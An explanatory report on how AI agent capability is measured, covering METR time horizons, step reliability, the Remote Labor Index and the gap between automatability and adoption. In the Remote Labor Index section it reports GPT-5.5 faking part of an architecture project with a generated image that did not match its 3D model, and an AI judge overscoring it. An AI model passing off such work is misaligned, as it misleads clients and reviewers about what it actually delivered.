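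In March 2025 the best models had a horizon of about an hour. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported that by November 2026 public models had reached up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks with checkable answers. It estimated that the horizon was doubling about every 3.6 months, or growing roughly tenfold per year. Twenty-seven hours is more than three working days, so these tasks include a good deal of planning, debugging and changing course. METR doesn't count a thousand one-hour problems as a thousand-hour task, because a thousand workers could each do one.

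The trend in METR's time horizons is more trustworthy than their exact lengths. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's earlier data, allowing for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans, and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10%. But a plausible systematic error in those human times could make the horizons themselves 2.3 times too long or too short.

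The same proportional increase in how long a task takes people can make it much harder for AI or barely harder at all. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, used results from 228 tasks and 26 AI systems to show that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks are almost equally hard for AI. Getting from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than getting from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

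### What the tasks leave out

METR's tasks are mostly self-contained software work with clear instructions, and a computer can score them. The people who attempt them have no background on the project, like a new hire or a freelancer. Most jobs involve working with other people, interpreting incomplete requirements and knowing what was done before. METR has found that AI agents do worse on messier tasks, and that their performance drops substantially when people judge the whole result instead of running automatic tests. In one comparison from March 2026, summarized in METR's *Notes*, the maintainers of software projects would have rejected about half of the AI-written changes that passed the tests.

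Some tasks in the newest set need judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) relays two results from MIT Technology Review. When models designed new tests of AI for METR's researchers, the researchers considered none of the tests useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. These results fit the weak research taste that AI agents showed when they had to answer an open question.

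One would expect uneven progress from the way developers train models. In *Have AI capabilities accelerated?*, Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found recent acceleration on three measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics. It warned that progress may not have sped up in the same way on work whose answers are harder to check.

### Why long jobs need reliable steps

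A 50% success rate would get most employees fired. Joining tasks together makes the problem worse, because a job with several steps can fail at any of them. Suppose a job has ten steps, an agent gets each one right 95% of the time, and a single mistake ruins the result. If the mistakes are independent, the chance that the whole job succeeds is

0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60

At 99% per step, it rises to about 90%. The difference grows with the number of steps.

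| Reliability of each step | Ten steps all succeed | A hundred steps all succeed |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 60% | 0.6% |
| 99% | 90% | 37% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% |

Cutting an agent's error rate per step from 5% to 1% reduces its failure rate on ten-step jobs from about 40% to about 10%, though the improvement may look small on a test of single tasks. This is one way a difference of degree can look like a difference in kind, because an agent that can do every step may be useless for the whole job until its error rate falls far enough, and then become useful quite suddenly.

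Agents can also catch mistakes. Suppose each step succeeds 95% of the time on the first try. If a test reveals every error and the agent gets one more try at each step, the success rate per step rises to 99.75%, and all ten steps succeed about 98% of the time. If the agent notices only half its errors, all ten succeed about 77% of the time. Agents should therefore manage long programming jobs, which have many automatic tests, well before they manage equally long jobs where mistakes go unnoticed. A commenter on *METR Time Horizons*, a blog post from early 2026, adds that people need higher reliability when failures are serious or hard to spot.

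Data from inside AI companies support some of this. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares extrapolations from METR's measure with the length of real tasks that agents at OpenAI and Google complete 80% of the time. One extrapolation gives 26.7 hours, which Naam calculates is 133 times OpenAI's own figure and 177 times Google's. That would put the companies' figures at about 12 and 9 minutes.

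Naam concludes that the popular charts are badly misleading. They seem to be a poor guide to everyday work, but twelve minutes understates what the agents can do. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that OpenAI's agents finish 46% of research tasks that take two to four hours. Success thus falls only from 80% to 46% when tasks are about fifteen times as long, so length can't be the main reason for failure. The type of work matters a great deal, since the same agents succeed at 79% of checks on training runs but only 25% of complex coding tasks for inference, the software that runs finished models.

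Some of the tasks that staff delegate may also be impossible, an objection Naam discusses. Nobody measured how often people would have succeeded at the same tasks without help.

### Complete projects for paying clients

The Remote Labor Index tests whether AI can do whole jobs, including combining their separate tasks. The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, and the data company Scale AI created it from real freelance assignments. According to Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index*, it has 240 projects from 23 fields, such as architecture, animation and data analysis, and the projects took professionals more than 6,000 hours in total. Scale AI puts the median project at about 11.5 hours and $200. The automation rate is the share of projects in which people judge the AI's work to be at least as good as the professional's.

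In late 2025 the best agent completed 2.5% of the tasks, and in June 2026 the leading score was still only 4.17%. Udari Madhushani Sehwag of Scale AI said that agents could do parts of a project but usually not all of it. They had trouble understanding the brief, completing every component and combining them into a coherent whole. Sehwag didn't expect rapid improvement, according to 商傳媒's *AI Agent表現不如預期 新研究揭不到5%任務能獨力完成* (2026) ("AI agents fall short of expectations").

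Claude Fable 5 then raised the record to 15.8%, less than a year after the benchmark's release, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. Part of the gain probably came from a better setup. Agents had more than 30 professional applications and up to 24 hours per project, and a second agent criticised each draft as a demanding client would. But with the same kind of setup, the older models Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 scored only 8.3% and 6.3%.

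Fable 5 still failed on more than five projects in six. When a client wanted a ring redesigned around a different stone, its version was much better than earlier models' but had crude prongs that no jeweller would accept. GPT-5.5 faked part of an architecture project by using an image generator to make an attractive picture of a bathroom that didn't match its crude 3D model. Catching this required opening the 3D model in the right software. The researchers also built an AI judge as a possible replacement for human judges, but it gave GPT-5.5 a score of 17.9%, almost three times the true figure.

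The projects that took people longest weren't the hardest for AI. Models failed at some quick jobs, such as transcribing music, and finished in minutes some digital art and coding that would take a person hours. The Center for AI Safety therefore concluded that time horizons don't work for this mixture of projects. A 27-hour horizon in software is little help in predicting how an agent would do on a 27-hour animation.

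AI can score low on whole projects even when it is quite good at their parts. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) tested AI on tasks that they and their colleagues at Epoch AI do regularly, such as graphic design and planning research projects. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra met about 65% of the requirements on average. In a colleague's similar, earlier test of his own job, AI had failed every task. But a client who needs all the requirements met might reject most work that meets 65% of them.

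AI has improved fairly steadily across many kinds of office work. In *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) collected more than 60,000 judgements from experienced workers on over 6,000 tasks from the US Department of Labor's lists. They found little sign of AI suddenly mastering one small group of tasks while making no progress on the rest. This is evidence against the view that automation is a series of unrelated tricks. They included only tasks that a language model could attempt in text, so the result is not evidence about plumbing or nursing.

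Even a score of 100% on the Remote Labor Index wouldn't mean that AI could replace a profession. *What do "economic value" benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) points out that the projects are well defined and largely self-contained. Before each project began, somebody had already found the client, discussed what the client wanted and written it down.

### Where the remaining work goes

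When AI takes over some steps of a job, the other steps can take up more of people's time. Suppose the scientists in a laboratory think of ten hypotheses a month and can test all ten. If AI helps them think of fifteen but they can still test only ten, the backlog grows by five a month. They might then spend the hours AI saves them running experiments or choosing which hypotheses to test.

Bank tellers' work shifted in a similar way when cash machines took over much of their counting. Such a shift shows that the job involved more than the automated steps, but it doesn't show that the remaining steps can't be automated.

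OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced in September that the company had built an automated "research intern" that could carry out well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People at OpenAI still set the research priorities, judge which ideas and results to pursue, and decide whether to scale up, pause or release a system. They may do some of this work because AI can't yet do it well. But people could keep making the decision to release a system for as long as they want to be responsible for it, however good AI's judgement becomes.

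### Ability and adoption

Cunningham and colleagues distinguish automatability, which is what AI can do, from automation, which is what employers use it for. Research is automatable once AI can make improvements as good as those of human researchers at the same cost, but companies might still employ people because of regulation or because new methods spread slowly.

Earlier technologies show how long this can take. Thomas Edison opened his first commercial power stations in 1882, but in 1900 electric motors supplied only about 5% of the mechanical power in American factories. Factory owners had to rearrange their buildings to get the full benefit. Whole occupations rarely disappear, even over decades. The economist James Bessen found that only one of the roughly 270 occupations in the 1950 US census, elevator operator, had vanished mainly because of automation.

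People have taken up AI faster than they took up electricity. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* estimates that close to 53% of the population was using generative AI within three years of its mass-market release. But this figure is weak evidence of how much work employers have handed over to AI, because it also counts people who only ask a chatbot for a recipe. Freelance work seems to be changing as well as disappearing. OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier*, a study with the freelancing platform Upwork, found that demand was shifting between services and that projects involving AI had larger budgets and more hours.

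Employment figures are a poor test of whether AI has general intelligence. A capable system could leave employment unchanged for years if companies were slow to reorganise or the law required a human signature. Employers could also replace people with a system that does the work worse but costs much less.
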